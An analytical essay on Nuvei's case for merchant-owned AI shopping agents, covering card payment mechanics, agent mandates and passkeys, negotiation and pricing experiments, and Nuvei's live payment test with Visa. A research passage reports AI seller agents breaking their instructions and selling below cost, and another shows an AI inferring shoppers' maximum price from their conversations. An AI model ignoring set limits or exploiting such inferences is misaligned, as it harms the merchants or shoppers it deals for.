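# Nuvei's argument that merchants should build their own AI shopping agents

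## What Nuvei said and the background to it

A shopping agent is an AI system that finds products for a shopper and may also place the order and pay. On 16 November 2026, PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments and digital commerce, published an interview about these agents with Advait Sinha, global head of product at the payment company Nuvei. PYMNTS's headline, *Nuvei Says Merchants Need Their Own AI Shopping Agents* (2026), summarizes Sinha's claim that businesses that sell online should have their own shopping agents.

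Payments Dive, another trade publication, describes Nuvei as a Canadian payments processor. Nuvei takes card payments for online shops and other businesses. Its seller profile on the Adobe Commerce Marketplace lists services including card acquiring, processing and checkout, with direct connections to Visa, Mastercard, American Express and UnionPay. In July, Nuvei (2026) said it reached more than 200 markets. When the interview came out, Nuvei was waiting to complete its purchase of the payment company Payoneer, as PYMNTS had reported six days earlier in *Affirm and Nuvei Seek Bigger Roles in Merchants' Payment Operations* (2026). Nuvei is also building a product for payments by AI agents, so Sinha's advice concerns a market where the company plans to sell.

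Several of Sinha's colleagues have publicly made related arguments, including chair and chief executive Phil Fayer, vice president of payment partnerships Mentxu Triviño, and director of AI and analytics Asaf Ben Gal. Their statements help explain Nuvei's position but are not Sinha's own.

PYMNTS keeps the full article behind a sign-up form. Without signing up, readers can see only the headline, a one-sentence summary, three highlights and the start of the first sentence. According to the summary, Sinha argues that merchants should build their own agents and explains a payment test with Visa. According to the first sentence, merchants preparing to sell to AI agents have two decisions to make, but the visible text ends before naming them. Sinha's own words are also behind the form, and neither they nor the two decisions can be reliably guessed.

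PYMNTS wrote the one-line highlights, one of which is that errors by agents leave merchants and consumers seeking clarity about who is liable. The *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), produced by the publication's research arm, PYMNTS Intelligence, with Visa, also described liability standards as emerging but far from consistent. Its findings suggest that the rules are less ready than the technology, since the payment companies that serve merchants reported 92% confidence that they could adapt their existing systems.

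Another highlight is that retailer-owned agents give sellers more say over the shopping experience. Of the three highlights, only this one bears directly on who should own the agent, and it is a modest claim because having more say does not necessarily increase sales. Uncertain liability is a problem whoever runs the agent. It may even be a reason for merchants not to own one, because a merchant has fewer others to blame when its own agent makes a mistake.

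The remaining highlight is that Nuvei's payment test still required the shopper's approval before the automated checkout. "Approval" could mean that the shopper confirmed the particular purchase, or set rules in advance and let the agent buy within them. In its announcement of the test, Nuvei mentions spending caps and approved categories, which fits the second reading without ruling out the first. The distinction matters because a shopper who only sets limits has handed over the decision to buy, while one who confirms each order just has a more convenient checkout.

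### An ordinary card payment

An AI shopping agent disturbs the usual course of a card payment. Without an agent, a shopper finds a €90 jacket on a small fashion shop's website and types a card number into the checkout page. The shop sends the card details and the amount to its acquirer, a company that accepts card payments on merchants' behalf. Nuvei is one such company. The acquirer sends the payment request to a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, whose rules and systems connect acquirers with the banks that issue cards. The network identifies the bank that issued the shopper's card from the first digits of the card number and forwards the request there.

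That bank, the issuer, decides whether to approve the purchase. It checks that the card is valid, that the shopper has the money or the credit, and that the purchase does not look like fraud. In Europe it often also requires the shopper to confirm the purchase with a fingerprint or a code, normally before the request for approval goes out. The issuer's answer travels back along the same route within seconds.

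The approval, called authorisation, is a promise to pay, and no money has moved yet. The acquirer later submits the finished sale through the network, which is called clearing. In settlement, the issuer pays the acquirer and the acquirer pays the shop, with each company in the chain taking its fee.

People in the business call this the four-party model, after the shopper, the merchant, the acquirer and the issuer. The network links the four but isn't counted as one of them. If the jacket never arrives, or the shopper says that somebody else ordered it, the issuer can take the money back from the acquirer, which takes it from the shop. This is called a chargeback. If the shop has gone out of business, the acquirer can be left with the loss, which is one reason acquirers vet merchants before accepting them. In September, PYMNTS reported in *Nuvei Case Turns Chargebacks Into an FTC Warning Sign*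 (2026) on two US Federal Trade Commission cases, one involving Nuvei, that made it matter more how much processors know about the merchants they approve.

The shop in this example is the merchant of record, the business legally responsible for the sale, including refunds and disputes. The term becomes important when customers shop through another company's software instead of the shop's own website.

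### The same purchase through an agent

Now suppose the jacket is out of stock, and the shopper tells an agent to buy it in medium when it comes back, for no more than €100. Two weeks later the jacket is back at €90, and the agent orders it while the shopper is asleep. In a webinar that Nuvei (2026) published in August, Andreas Moos of Arvato Systems, a technology company that works for merchants, described purchases like this as a sensible early use of agents.

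Agentic commerce generally means buying and selling in which an AI agent carries out some of the steps a person used to take. Nuvei's *Agentic commerce*, an explainer on the company's website, limits the term to cases in which the agent completes the purchase. An agent that compares jackets but leaves a human to pay is only assisting. Purchases completed by an agent are the ones that cause problems for the card system, because the agent starts the payment. Adrian Trache, Visa's head of product for Southern Europe, said in the August webinar that online, mobile and social shopping had all left that step to the shopper.

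The ordinary payment chain relies on a human at several points. According to Nuvei, authentication is designed for a person who can approve in the moment, fraud scoring is based on patterns of human behaviour, and dispute rules are written for a cardholder who made the payment. In the jacket example, the person who could supply the fingerprint is in bed, and the fraud system registers an order placed by software in the middle of the night. If the shopper complains in the morning, "I did not buy this" is only partly true, because the agent placed the order on the shopper's behalf. Albu (2026), reporting for the payments publication The Paypers on an earlier webinar with Triviño, described agents' transactions as largely invisible in the existing infrastructure. An issuer that cannot tell an agent's order from a person's has to judge it by standards made for people.

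The industry's answer is to keep the existing chain and add a few things to it. One is the mandate, a checkable record of what the shopper authorised the agent to buy and the limits they set. For the jacket, it would record the item, the size, the €100 ceiling and the shopper's consent. If the agent had bought a €140 coat instead, comparing the order with the mandate would show that it had exceeded its instructions. Triviño argued in the Nuvei webinar that a mandate has to hold up long after checkout, through returns and disputes, which is when someone would need to check a purchase like the €140 coat against it.

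The agent also needs a way to pay. Giving it the card number would be unsafe, so it gets a tokenised credential, a substitute for the card number that can be limited to one agent, merchant or use. Phone wallets such as Apple Pay already rely on such substitutes, and Trache said that Visa was using its existing tokenisation system, extended to identify the agent. A thief who copied a credential limited to the jacket shop could not use it anywhere else. The mandate can also set limits, but its purpose is to provide evidence that the shopper wanted this purchase, which is needed because an agent with a valid credential can still buy the wrong coat.

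From here the request goes through the acquirer and the network to the issuer as before, with some extra information attached. Trache said that Visa is adding data fields to the authorisation and clearing messages to identify the agent and confirm the mandate and the shopper's intent, but would not list the fields in public. Trache also expects the fields to raise approval rates. That is plausible, because issuers decline requests they cannot recognise, but the forecast comes from a company with a product to promote. The issuer still approves or declines the request, and the money settles in the usual way.

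All of this requires the agent, the shop and the payment companies to exchange orders and payments through a shared technical standard, called an agent protocol. There are many such protocols. Nuvei names ACP from OpenAI, UCP and AP2 from Google, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay from the card networks, and MCP, which it credits to Microsoft although Anthropic introduced it. MCP is a general standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, while AP2 deals specifically with payment. Trache noted that some protocols compete while others serve different stages of a transaction. In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), PYMNTS warned merchants not to wait for a single winner, which it said would probably not emerge.

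Constantinescu, also writing for The Paypers, reported that merchants remain liable for disputes by default even when an AI agent carries out the transaction. So the jacket shop may have to refund an order that an agent placed, even if the shop had no influence on the agent's choice.

### Whose agent it is

Sinha's claim is about who owns the agent, which the example has not yet specified. *Agentic commerce 101*, a Nuvei-branded website, uses the industry's usual distinction between merchant agents and outside agents. A merchant agent, or first-party agent, is one that a merchant runs under its own brand, on its own site, app or message channel. The agent in the example was a merchant agent if the shopper gave the instruction to an assistant on the jacket shop's website or to the shop's WhatsApp account. An outside agent, or third-party agent, belongs to another company and can buy from many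 merchants. ChatGPT and Gemini are the standard examples.

The payment chain is much the same whether the shopper uses the shop's own agent or an outside one, but the concerns differ. The shop knows its own agent and controls what it offers. The shopper is dealing with a familiar brand, but one with every reason to recommend its own jacket. An outside agent can look at twenty shops and pick the best jacket, but the shop doesn't know the agent, which has to prove that it is acting for a real customer.

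The distinction is less clear than the two names suggest, partly because a merchant agent need not talk to shoppers at all. In Nuvei's *The four layers powering agentic commerce* (2026), Ben Gal imagined a public agent requesting a £120 running shoe that ships by Tuesday, and a merchant agent selling to it by putting together the best offer the shop can make. This would reconcile PYMNTS's headline, about merchants having agents, with its opening line, about merchants selling to agents, but it is unclear whether Sinha had this in mind.

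Merchants and outside agents can also each handle part of a purchase. The grocery service Instacart once offered a checkout inside ChatGPT. According to Nuvei, after OpenAI pulled back from that arrangement, ChatGPT continued to find products and Instacart took over checkout and delivery. Nuvei thinks this division works today but expects it to be out of date within three years.

### Two tests that involve Visa

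Visa was involved in two different tests in 2026. The payment test, which Nuvei announced on 2 July with Visa, Arvato Systems and the fashion brand Kings and Priests, was a live purchase through a merchant agent. It checked whether a payment started by an agent would clear through real banks. The benchmark, Visa's own study of 5 November, measured how well AI models choose products. Visa (2026) gave 22 models 15 shopping tasks and counted 42.8% of the runs as failures. A payment can clear even if the agent bought the wrong product, so success in the payment test is not evidence that the agent chose well.

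The summary and highlights of the PYMNTS interview point to the July purchase rather than the benchmark. They describe a payment test as Nuvei's and mention a shopper's approval before checkout. A reader in mid-November who saw the words "Visa payment test" could easily have thought of the benchmark, because PYMNTS published the interview only 11 days after its release. The benchmark had made the news that same day, when Roberts (2026) covered it for the business magazine Fortune in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*. The highlight about agent errors would fit the benchmark, but nothing in PYMNTS's public text connects the two.

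### The two positions

Sinha argues that merchants should build their own shopping agents, which would give them more say over how their customers shop. The rival position is that merchants should make their products and checkouts usable by outside agents, because more and more shoppers will start there. Stripe and PayPal, two of the largest online payment companies, both recommend this. Stripe's *Agentic commerce* tells online sellers to publish structured product data and build checkouts that work without a human, and PayPal's *AI and the New Storefront* urges them to make sure they can sell "wherever customers choose to start". Like Nuvei, both companies make money from payments and stand to gain if merchants follow their advice.

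Nobody in this dispute says that merchants must choose between building their own shopping agents and supporting outside ones. Nuvei promised first-party agents "today" and third-party agents "when the market demands", and Fayer described the goal as a layer that lets any agent pay, on any protocol. The disagreement is over which a merchant with a limited budget should pay for first, and how much control it loses if it starts with outside agents.

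## The argument for a merchant's own agent

Sinha's reasoning is behind a sign-up form at PYMNTS, but other people at Nuvei and at its partner Arvato Systems have given theirs publicly. Together, their reasons form an argument with five premises that is stronger than any one of them has made alone.

1. Outside agents increasingly decide which merchants shoppers see. Ben Gal argued this in February, in the article for Nuvei on four layers of agents. Moos of Arvato Systems has called ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI answers the new gatekeepers.
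2. Good product data makes a merchant visible to these agents but gives it no control over the offer, the brand or the outcome. This is Ben Gal's point too. The nearest thing to it in the public part of the Sinha interview is the highlight about sellers having more say.
3. A merchant's own agent can use live stock, delivery and customer data that an outsider lacks. Ben Gal wrote about the stock and delivery data, and Moos has spoken about the customer data.
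4. The customer relationship stays with the merchant. In the August webinar from Nuvei, Moos warned that a shopper who buys through an outside agent may never see the shop, its listings or its ads.
5. The merchant can learn on its own ground before it opens up to outside agents. In July, Nuvei announced that its customer advisory board had named first-party agents as the immediate priority, with outside agents to follow as the market develops.

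If all of this holds, a merchant should have its own agent, and should probably build it before spending much on anyone else's.

The claim about gatekeepers is the easiest to accept, although Nuvei's *When agents start selling* (March 2026) complicates it. The article argues that agents mostly reflect the brands their users already trust and give weight to independent reviews and press coverage. If so, a merchant that wants ChatGPT to recommend it should spend money on its reputation, because its own agent would do little at that stage of the sale.

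Ben Gal's own checklist for becoming visible weakens the claim about live data. It tells merchants to keep stock and prices synchronised in real time and to offer a checkout that agents can use. A merchant that follows this advice has already given outsiders much of the live data that was supposed to be its advantage. It still knows things they don't, such as its profit margin on each shoe, how far it would cut the price to clear old stock, and what a returning customer bought last year. That knowledge is valuable mainly if the merchant's agent is free to vary the offer between customers.

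Triviño said in the webinar that the customer relationship "needs to stay with the merchant", and few merchants would disagree. But the audience did not seem very worried about it. In a live poll on their main concern, fraud and trust, the choice of protocol, and commercial readiness received almost equal shares of the vote, while customer relationships and data received less. The result surprised the moderator, Dwayne Gefferie. The poll was informal and its respondents had chosen to attend a Nuvei event, so it is weak evidence either way.

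The advisory board's endorsement is limited evidence for the argument. Nuvei's announcement doesn't say how many merchants took part or what options they had. The board met in the week of the announcement, but Triviño said the first conversation with Visa about the pilot took place roughly a year earlier, so Nuvei was already well into a project on merchant agents when these customers endorsed the idea. Moos gave a more practical reason for merchants to start on their own sites. Moos described autonomy as a dial that a merchant can set low at first, for example with a monthly refill of pet food, where a mistake does little harm, and turn up as customers gain confidence. The merchant also sets the rules on its own site, though Moos added that rules that depart from the usual standard can destroy trust when something goes wrong.

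### The four layers and the running shoe

Ben Gal's article divides the coming market into four layers of agents. Consumer AI platforms such as ChatGPT find products and merchants. Merchant agents put together offers. Payment agents, which companies like Nuvei run, check for fraud, choose each payment's route and handle disputes. Scheme agents, which belong to the card networks (also called schemes), establish which agent is paying and on whose behalf.

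The argument is partly a forecast. Ben Gal conceded that people still usually complete purchases themselves on conventional websites, and said agents had advanced furthest in trade between businesses. The forecast also suits Nuvei, a payment company, because Ben Gal expects merchants to deal with payment companies mainly through their own agents.

According to Ben Gal, an outside agent treats products as rows in a table. It mostly ignores the homepage and banners, compares attributes, prices and delivery times across merchants, and routinely skips products with missing data. Ben Gal wrote that merchants that fill in at least 95% of the attributes often report being more visible, but gave no source for the figure.

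In Ben Gal's example, a shopper requests a £120 running shoe shipping by Tuesday. The example doesn't specify the shop's stock or prices, so the ones here are made up. The outside agent sends the request to several shops. At one of them, the merchant agent first has to work out whether £120 is the most the shopper will pay or only a rough price, and whether the shoe must leave the warehouse or arrive by Tuesday. The agent can ask for clarification, which a table of products can't do.

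Suppose the answers are a £120 limit and dispatch by Tuesday. The merchant agent searches the catalogue and checks each candidate against stock and shipping. It finds a £115 shoe, but the only warehouse that has it can't send it before Thursday. It also finds a £130 shoe in a city-centre store that can go out on Monday. Neither fits the request, but the shop allows its agent to apply promotions, so the agent offers the £130 shoe for £120 with dispatch on Monday, and mentions the £115 one in case the shopper can wait.

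The outside agent compares this with the other shops' offers and takes the best one to the shopper. If the shopper accepts, the payment agent checks the order for fraud and the card network confirms which agent is paying.

With only product data, the outside agent would have found one shoe that would arrive too late and another that was too expensive, and looked elsewhere. The shop would never have known that it had nearly made a sale. This is the strongest part of Ben Gal's case.

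The shop gave up £10, which was worth it only if the shopper would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The outside agent also still selected which offers the shopper saw, so the shop could have done nothing if ChatGPT had ranked a competitor higher. The merchant agent gave the shop control over its own offer, which is less than the "owning outcomes" Ben Gal writes about.

### Two jobs under one name

Nuvei uses the term "merchant agent" for two kinds of agent. In Ben Gal's running shoe example, the merchant's agent answers another company's agent. In the purchase Nuvei tested with Visa, and in Moos's pet food example, it serves a person who has already come to the merchant. A business could build either kind without the other, and the five premises don't support them equally.

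The fear of gatekeepers is a reason for a merchant's agent to respond to outside agents. An assistant on the merchant's own website can't reach shoppers who never visit the site, and it will serve fewer people as more shopping starts in ChatGPT. The complaint that product data gives merchants no control over the offer is another reason, because that offer is the one an outside agent is evaluating.

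Keeping the customer relationship is a reason to serve visitors directly. When an outside agent places the order, the merchant may get a name and a delivery address, but the customer's conversation was with another company. The case for learning on the merchant's own site also concerns its own visitors. Live stock and delivery data are useful both for serving those visitors and for answering outside agents. Customer data is much less useful when a request comes from ChatGPT and the merchant can't tell which customer it is for.

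The worry that makes the argument urgent calls for a different kind of agent from the one the advisory board asked for. A merchant that follows the board's suggestion and builds an assistant for its website will not yet have done anything about ChatGPT. Nuvei says the same controls will later extend to outside agents. That may be true of payments, but it is less obviously true of selling, because an assistant that is good at helping a hesitant person choose a sofa can't necessarily make a competitive offer to a machine.

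In both cases, Moos advises merchants to begin by getting their product data right, to the point of zero defects. Stripe, on the rival side, also starts with product data, so both sides would have a merchant spend its first money in much the same way.

### Serving the merchant's own visitors

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports a series of field experiments with real shoppers at a large cross-border online retail platform, which added generative AI to seven parts of its business over 2023 and 2024. The experiments involved millions of users and products. The effect on sales ranged from no detectable increase to a 16.3% rise, depending on how much the AI added to what the platform was already doing.

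According to Tannenbaum's (2026) summary in *Selling in the Wild*, the 16.3% came from a chatbot that answered questions before a sale. The comparison group had no such service. A merchant that already answers its customers' questions well should expect a smaller effect.

Tannenbaum's own trial is closer to what Nuvei proposes. Between May and September 2026, 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to see no agent, a sales agent called Javo that was trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, or an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in an identical chat window. On the 85 sites that took orders or bookings, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). Returns and complaints did not increase.

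Tannenbaum founded and runs the company behind Javo, and the paper reports no independent statistical review or registration. Many of the sites came from the author's own network of clients and agencies. Javo brought in 16.9% more revenue per visitor than the GPT-5.2 agent, so the GPT-5.2 agent must have done about 6% worse than no agent, with a wide margin of error. If that is right, the wrong agent can reduce a merchant's revenue.

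But the 16.9% difference is itself hard to believe. Only about 8% of visitors wrote to either agent, and everyone else saw the same thing in both groups, so the whole difference must come from that 8%. Javo converted 21.6% more of them into customers, so unless its buyers also placed much bigger orders, they would have to account for more than three-quarters of the sites' revenue.

A good assistant probably does increase sales to people who are already on the site, and the retail platform's experiments support this. The size of the increase is uncertain, so a merchant would do well to run its own trial before relying on someone else's figure.

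### Whether it pays to let an agent negotiate

Ben Gal describes merchant agents as "active negotiating counterparts", a role that goes beyond good service. To test whether a merchant gains from such an agent, a researcher would need to compare two similar shops, one with an agent that negotiates and the other with fixed prices, complete product data and no agent. The experiments below instead test agents against other agents, mostly in simulations and with models that newer ones have replaced, so they provide only indirect evidence.

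In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which AI agents acted for up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent might have to find the lowest price for a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The researchers valued a fully met request at twice the average price of the items and subtracted what the customer paid. A purchase that missed any requirement was worth nothing to the customer, who still had to pay for it.

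Talking to the businesses helped the agents. With an ordinary search function, the stronger models did better for their customers than a simple rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, without information about outdoor seating. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

Conversation made up for missing information, which seems to support Ben Gal's case for a merchant agent that supplies what a listing leaves out. But it could not have beaten complete information, because the researchers calculated the best possible result with a rule that used every price and amenity and no conversation. A merchant can also provide complete information by publishing it.

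Speed helped a business most. Customers' agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding quickly at 10 to 30 times. In such a market, a shop whose agent replies within a second would do very well, and a slower competitor with a better shoe would rarely make a sale. This is a reason to have an agent, though perhaps not a lasting one. The advantage goes away once every shop replies within a second, or once the companies behind outside agents make those agents wait and compare offers.

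Customers did worse when there were more search results. When the number of results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026), which uses the same simulated market, adds that small changes in how a platform presents or ranks options can greatly alter the outcome. The platform's operator makes those choices, so merchants would still face a gatekeeper even if every one of them had an agent.

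Bansal and colleagues measured what customers gained, but a merchant will want to know what it would earn. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. The main experiment used 50 of the 100 real products they collected. The seller's agent was given the retail price and an estimated wholesale cost. The buyer's agent was given the retail price and a budget, which ranged from 20% above retail to 20% below wholesale. The agents had up to 30 rounds to agree.

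The seller's choice of model mattered far more than the buyer's. Changing the seller's model against a GPT-3.5 buyer moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, while changing the buyer's model against a GPT-3.5 seller moved it by only 2.6 points. Zhu and colleagues then looked at 39 negotiations that ended in a deal regardless of which models took part. Weak sellers facing DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, took in 9.5% less on average than DeepSeek-R1 did when selling to itself. A loss of that size would eliminate nearly half the profit of a shop with a 20% profit margin.

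This is a reason for a merchant that haggles to use a good agent. But even when the two sides were evenly matched, with DeepSeek-R1 playing both, the buyer got 6.11% off the retail price. A shop with fixed prices gives no discount and loses only the customers who won't buy without one. Which policy is more profitable depends on how many such customers there are, and the experiment had no fixed-price seller for comparison.

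Some sellers also broke their instructions and sold below cost. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did so in 7.91% of cases and o4-mini in 0.31%. A merchant can prevent this with ordinary software that blocks any price under a set floor. It is harder to write a rule that stops an agent from conceding too much while staying above the floor.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded employees' real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees each received $100 to trade with and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then negotiated in a Slack channel without further human involvement. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and honoured the deals from one, in which agents made 186 trades worth just over $4,000.

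In two of the versions, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the more powerful Claude Opus 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Buyers and sellers gained about equally from the better model here, so the large advantage that Zhu and colleagues found for sellers may be specific to their set-up.

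Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices set by people who gave that instruction. People with the weaker agent rated their deals just as fair as everyone else did. So a merchant probably can't make up for a weak model with clever instructions, and it may not notice how much money the model is losing unless it checks. It would have to keep up with whatever models OpenAI and Google use for their own agents. The best model may also depend on the buyer. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026) had six models sell to one another, and Qwen3-235B had the highest sales overall but did not come first with every buyer.

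Project Deal was a small experiment among colleagues who had volunteered. They also traded second-hand goods, which, unlike a new running shoe, have no list price, so haggling was the natural way to set a price.

A merchant agent can set prices without haggling, and *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models do this. The researchers work at Visa Research, but their simulation is separate from the payment test and the benchmark. One AI merchant competed with three simple pricing programs for 24 simulated customers over about 80 rounds. In every round, each merchant made each customer a single sealed offer of a version of the product at a set price. Each customer took the offer that gave the best value for money according to their own hidden preferences. A merchant that lost saw only the winning offer and had to guess why its own had lost.

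Claude Opus 4.6 earned the most of the 11 models, $2,976, but this was less than a third of what ideal pricing based on full information about every customer's preferences would have earned. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 77.9% of the sales, compared with 67.8% for Opus 4.6, but made less money because it charged too little. Thompson sampling, a statistical method from 1933, earned $1,426 and beat six of the 11 models at their basic settings.

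About halfway through, half of the customers changed their preferences without warning. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had learned fastest until then but were among the worst at adapting. Both ended up winning about 19 percentage points fewer sales from those customers than before.

Ahmed and colleagues caution that their customers are artificial and that the dollar figures are useful only for comparing models. Underpricing is still the mistake to worry about in the shop with the £130 shoe, because its agent can apply promotions. Anyone who judges the agent by the number of sales it closes will mistake a habit of cutting prices for success.

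An agent that takes part in the conversation can also infer how much the shopper would pay, which a merchant with only a product feed can't. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI buyer shop for wireless headphones from an AI seller. In half of the 720 conversations, the AI buyer received a description of a person, such as a consultant who flies a lot, but no budget. A separate model then read the conversation and estimated the most that person would pay.

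Its estimates rose almost exactly in line with the amounts the researchers had in mind, which ranged from $50 to $500, and were off by $48 on average. Removing personal details from the transcripts hardly changed this, because an agent's questions and the prices it hesitates over reveal enough. In the other conversations, the buyer's agent had a dollar budget that it was told to keep secret, and the estimates tracked that budget only weakly.

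Alavi and Nozari did not let the seller act on the estimates, so the experiment does not measure the extra revenue the seller could earn. That revenue could in principle be large, but shoppers would pay it, so a company whose agent is supposed to get its users a good price has a strong reason to prevent it. Alavi and Nozari suggest doing so by putting an intermediary between shopper and seller that hides the shopper's identity.

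## The live payment test with Visa

The negotiation experiments end once buyer and seller agree on a price. Nuvei's payment test with Visa covered the next step, in which the merchant's agent charges the shopper's card. The partners completed the test on 2 July 2026, and Nuvei announced it the same day. The public accounts, which come mostly from the companies involved, agree on the outline but leave gaps and differ somewhat on whose agent was used.

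### Who did what

Kings and Priests was the merchant, Nuvei processed the payments and Visa carried them over its network. The tokenised credential came from Visa Intelligent Commerce, a set of tools for companies that build or support shopping agents. On its developer site, Visa lists the main parts as consumer-approved purchase instructions, checks on the agent, tokenised credentials and network-level controls. Moos said in Nuvei's webinar that Arvato Systems handled everything before and after the payment, such as combining the product and customer information.

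The six issuers Nuvei named were Alpha Bank and Piraeus Bank in Greece, Bank of Cyprus, and Bank Leumi, CAL and MAX in Israel. Nuvei described them as partners "across Europe", but Trache said more accurately that the pilot also included issuers outside Europe. The six may have run fewer than six separate card operations, because Bank Leumi has announced an agreement for CAL to issue and operate its customers' credit cards.

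All six issuers were early members of Visa Agentic Ready, a programme that Visa (2026) launched in March to let banks try out payments started by agents. The banks use live cards at real merchants and, according to Visa, test each stage of a payment, from enrolling the card and replacing its number with a token to authenticating the shopper and authorising the purchase. The six issuers had therefore already agreed to prepare for this kind of payment, and the test does not show whether a bank outside the programme would have approved the same request.

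### The purchase in order

Nobody has published a full account of one purchase from start to finish. The public statements together give this sequence.

1. The shopper set limits. Nuvei mentions spending caps and approved categories, without the amounts or the categories.
2. The agent selected a product from Kings and Priests. Arvato Systems (2026) confirmed that the agent made the selection, but not what the product was, what it cost or how many others the agent considered.
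3. The shopper approved. This comes from PYMNTS, which reported that the test kept shopper approval before the automated checkout. It is unclear whether this was a separate step from setting the limits.
4. The agent started the payment with a tokenised Visa credential. The shopper did not go to a separate checkout page.
5. The shopper's card issuer authorised the payment. Nuvei's headline refers to one purchase "authorized across multiple issuers", but a card has only one issuer, so there must have been several purchases.
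6. The payment settled over Visa's live network. None of the companies has reported on delivery, returns or refunds.

The "approved categories" could be types of merchant or types of product. PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents 'Intelligent Commerce' Superpowers*, an article on the launch of these tools, lists dollar limits, merchant categories and real-time approval prompts among the controls a user can set. The Paypers, however, described the limits in the payment test as "approved purchase categories", which suggests types of product. The difference matters because the test used only one shop, Kings and Priests. A rule that allowed only fashion merchants would have blocked nothing there, while a rule that allowed shirts but not coats would have restricted what the agent could buy.

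The webinar's moderator, Gefferie, asked for the missing details. When invited to walk through the live transaction, Triviño talked about how the partners came together and what they learned. Moos was asked what the shopper had experienced and gave examples of what agents make possible, without saying that the test included any of them.

### How the issuer learns that the shopper agreed

Neither the token nor the mandate proves that the cardholder gave the instruction. Someone who picked up an unlocked phone could tell the agent to order a jacket, and both the token and the mandate would look valid. The shopper therefore has to authenticate, or prove that they are the cardholder.

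Visa's method is the payment passkey, a pair of linked cryptographic keys, one of which stays on the shopper's device. To approve something, the shopper unlocks that key with a fingerprint or face scan, and the device uses it to sign a one-time message. Visa checks the signature with the other key. The shopper never types a password, so a fake website can't steal one.

To order the jacket in the opening example, with its €100 limit, the shopper first adds a card to the agent. According to its developer documentation, Visa verifies the card details, issues a token specific to that agent and sets up a passkey on the shopper's device. The shopper then tells the agent to buy the jacket and confirms the instruction with a fingerprint.

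When the jacket comes back into stock at €90, the agent places the order and gives the shop the payment credentials. Visa's system checks that the agent's actions match the customer's purchase intent, according to the *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* from Cybersource, a payment company that Visa owns. This check should stop the agent from buying a €140 coat. When the request reaches Visa, Visa exchanges the token for the real card number and passes the request to the issuer, together with the new data fields about the agent and the mandate.

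Trache did not say whether the July payments carried these fields. If they did not, the issuers may have approved requests that looked much like ordinary online purchases.

According to Visa's documentation, the passkey authenticates the shopper's instruction when they ask the agent to buy something. The payment can happen later, even while the shopper is asleep. This is convenient, but it doesn't fit neatly with European law.

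The EU's rule on strong customer authentication normally requires a bank to check two of three things: something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). A passkey on a phone, unlocked with a fingerprint, covers two of them. But for an online payment, the shopper's approval must also be linked to a specific amount and payee, and "up to €100, whenever it comes back" doesn't specify an exact amount.

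The rule has exemptions, for example for some small payments. A shopper can also approve a fixed sum for the bank to set aside until the shop collects what it is owed. Hans Overeem, head of payments in the Netherlands at the Dutch bank ING, said of a different pilot that biometrics and "delayed capture" made flexible purchasing possible. Delayed capture means the bank approves the payment now and the shop collects the money later.

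A merchant agent has an advantage here because the shopper knows from the start which shop will receive the money. An outside agent that may buy from any of several shops can't name the payee until it has chosen one. It may then have to go back to the shopper for approval, or rely on an exemption. Nuvei has not made this argument in its accounts of the test, but it is a better reason to start with merchant agents in Europe than some that Nuvei has given.

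### Whether the test used passkeys

Neither Nuvei nor Arvato mentions passkeys in its account of the test, and nobody mentioned them in the webinar. Trache said the pilot let the partners confirm that the agent was "securely doing authentication", but did not name the method. In Nuvei's announcement, Mathieu Altwegg, Visa's head of product and solutions in Europe, said only that authentication would continue to evolve as the model scaled.

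On the same day as Nuvei's announcement, Visa (2026) said that payment passkeys had secured every transaction completed in its wider Agentic Ready programme. Altwegg linked the payment test to that programme, and all six issuers belonged to it, which suggests that the test used passkeys too.

But Visa also listed 31 issuers that had completed live purchases by agents with passkeys. The list includes Alpha Bank, Piraeus Bank and Bank of Cyprus, but not Bank Leumi, CAL and MAX, which Nuvei said that day had taken part in its test. Visa named four of the participating merchants, but not Kings and Priests, and did not mention Nuvei in its announcement.

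The Israeli issuers may be missing from Visa's list because they authenticated their customers in another way. The EU's rule does not bind them, and Visa presented the passkeys partly as a way to comply with it. Alternatively, the list may have been incomplete or covered a different set of purchases. The Spanish bank Santander isn't on it either, even though it had made a live purchase on a Visa card with an agent by March.

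The Greek and Cypriot cards therefore probably used passkeys, although their banks could be on the list because of purchases at other shops. The method used for the Israeli cards is unknown.

### What the shopper approved

Nuvei says on its website that an autonomous AI agent has completed a real payment, citing the July test. PYMNTS reported that the test still included shopper approval. Both can be true if "autonomous" means that the agent started the payment without the shopper visiting a checkout, though most people would take it to mean that the agent decided to buy.

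Nuvei's own explanation of these payments mixes the two meanings. According to *Agentic commerce 101*, the shopper sets a mandate in advance, such as a limit of $200 for a defined task. The accompanying diagram puts the shopper's authorisation after the agent has searched and compared products, and describes it as both confirming the intent to buy and setting the limit. A shopper who confirms at that point may well have seen the product, unlike one who sets a limit before the search.

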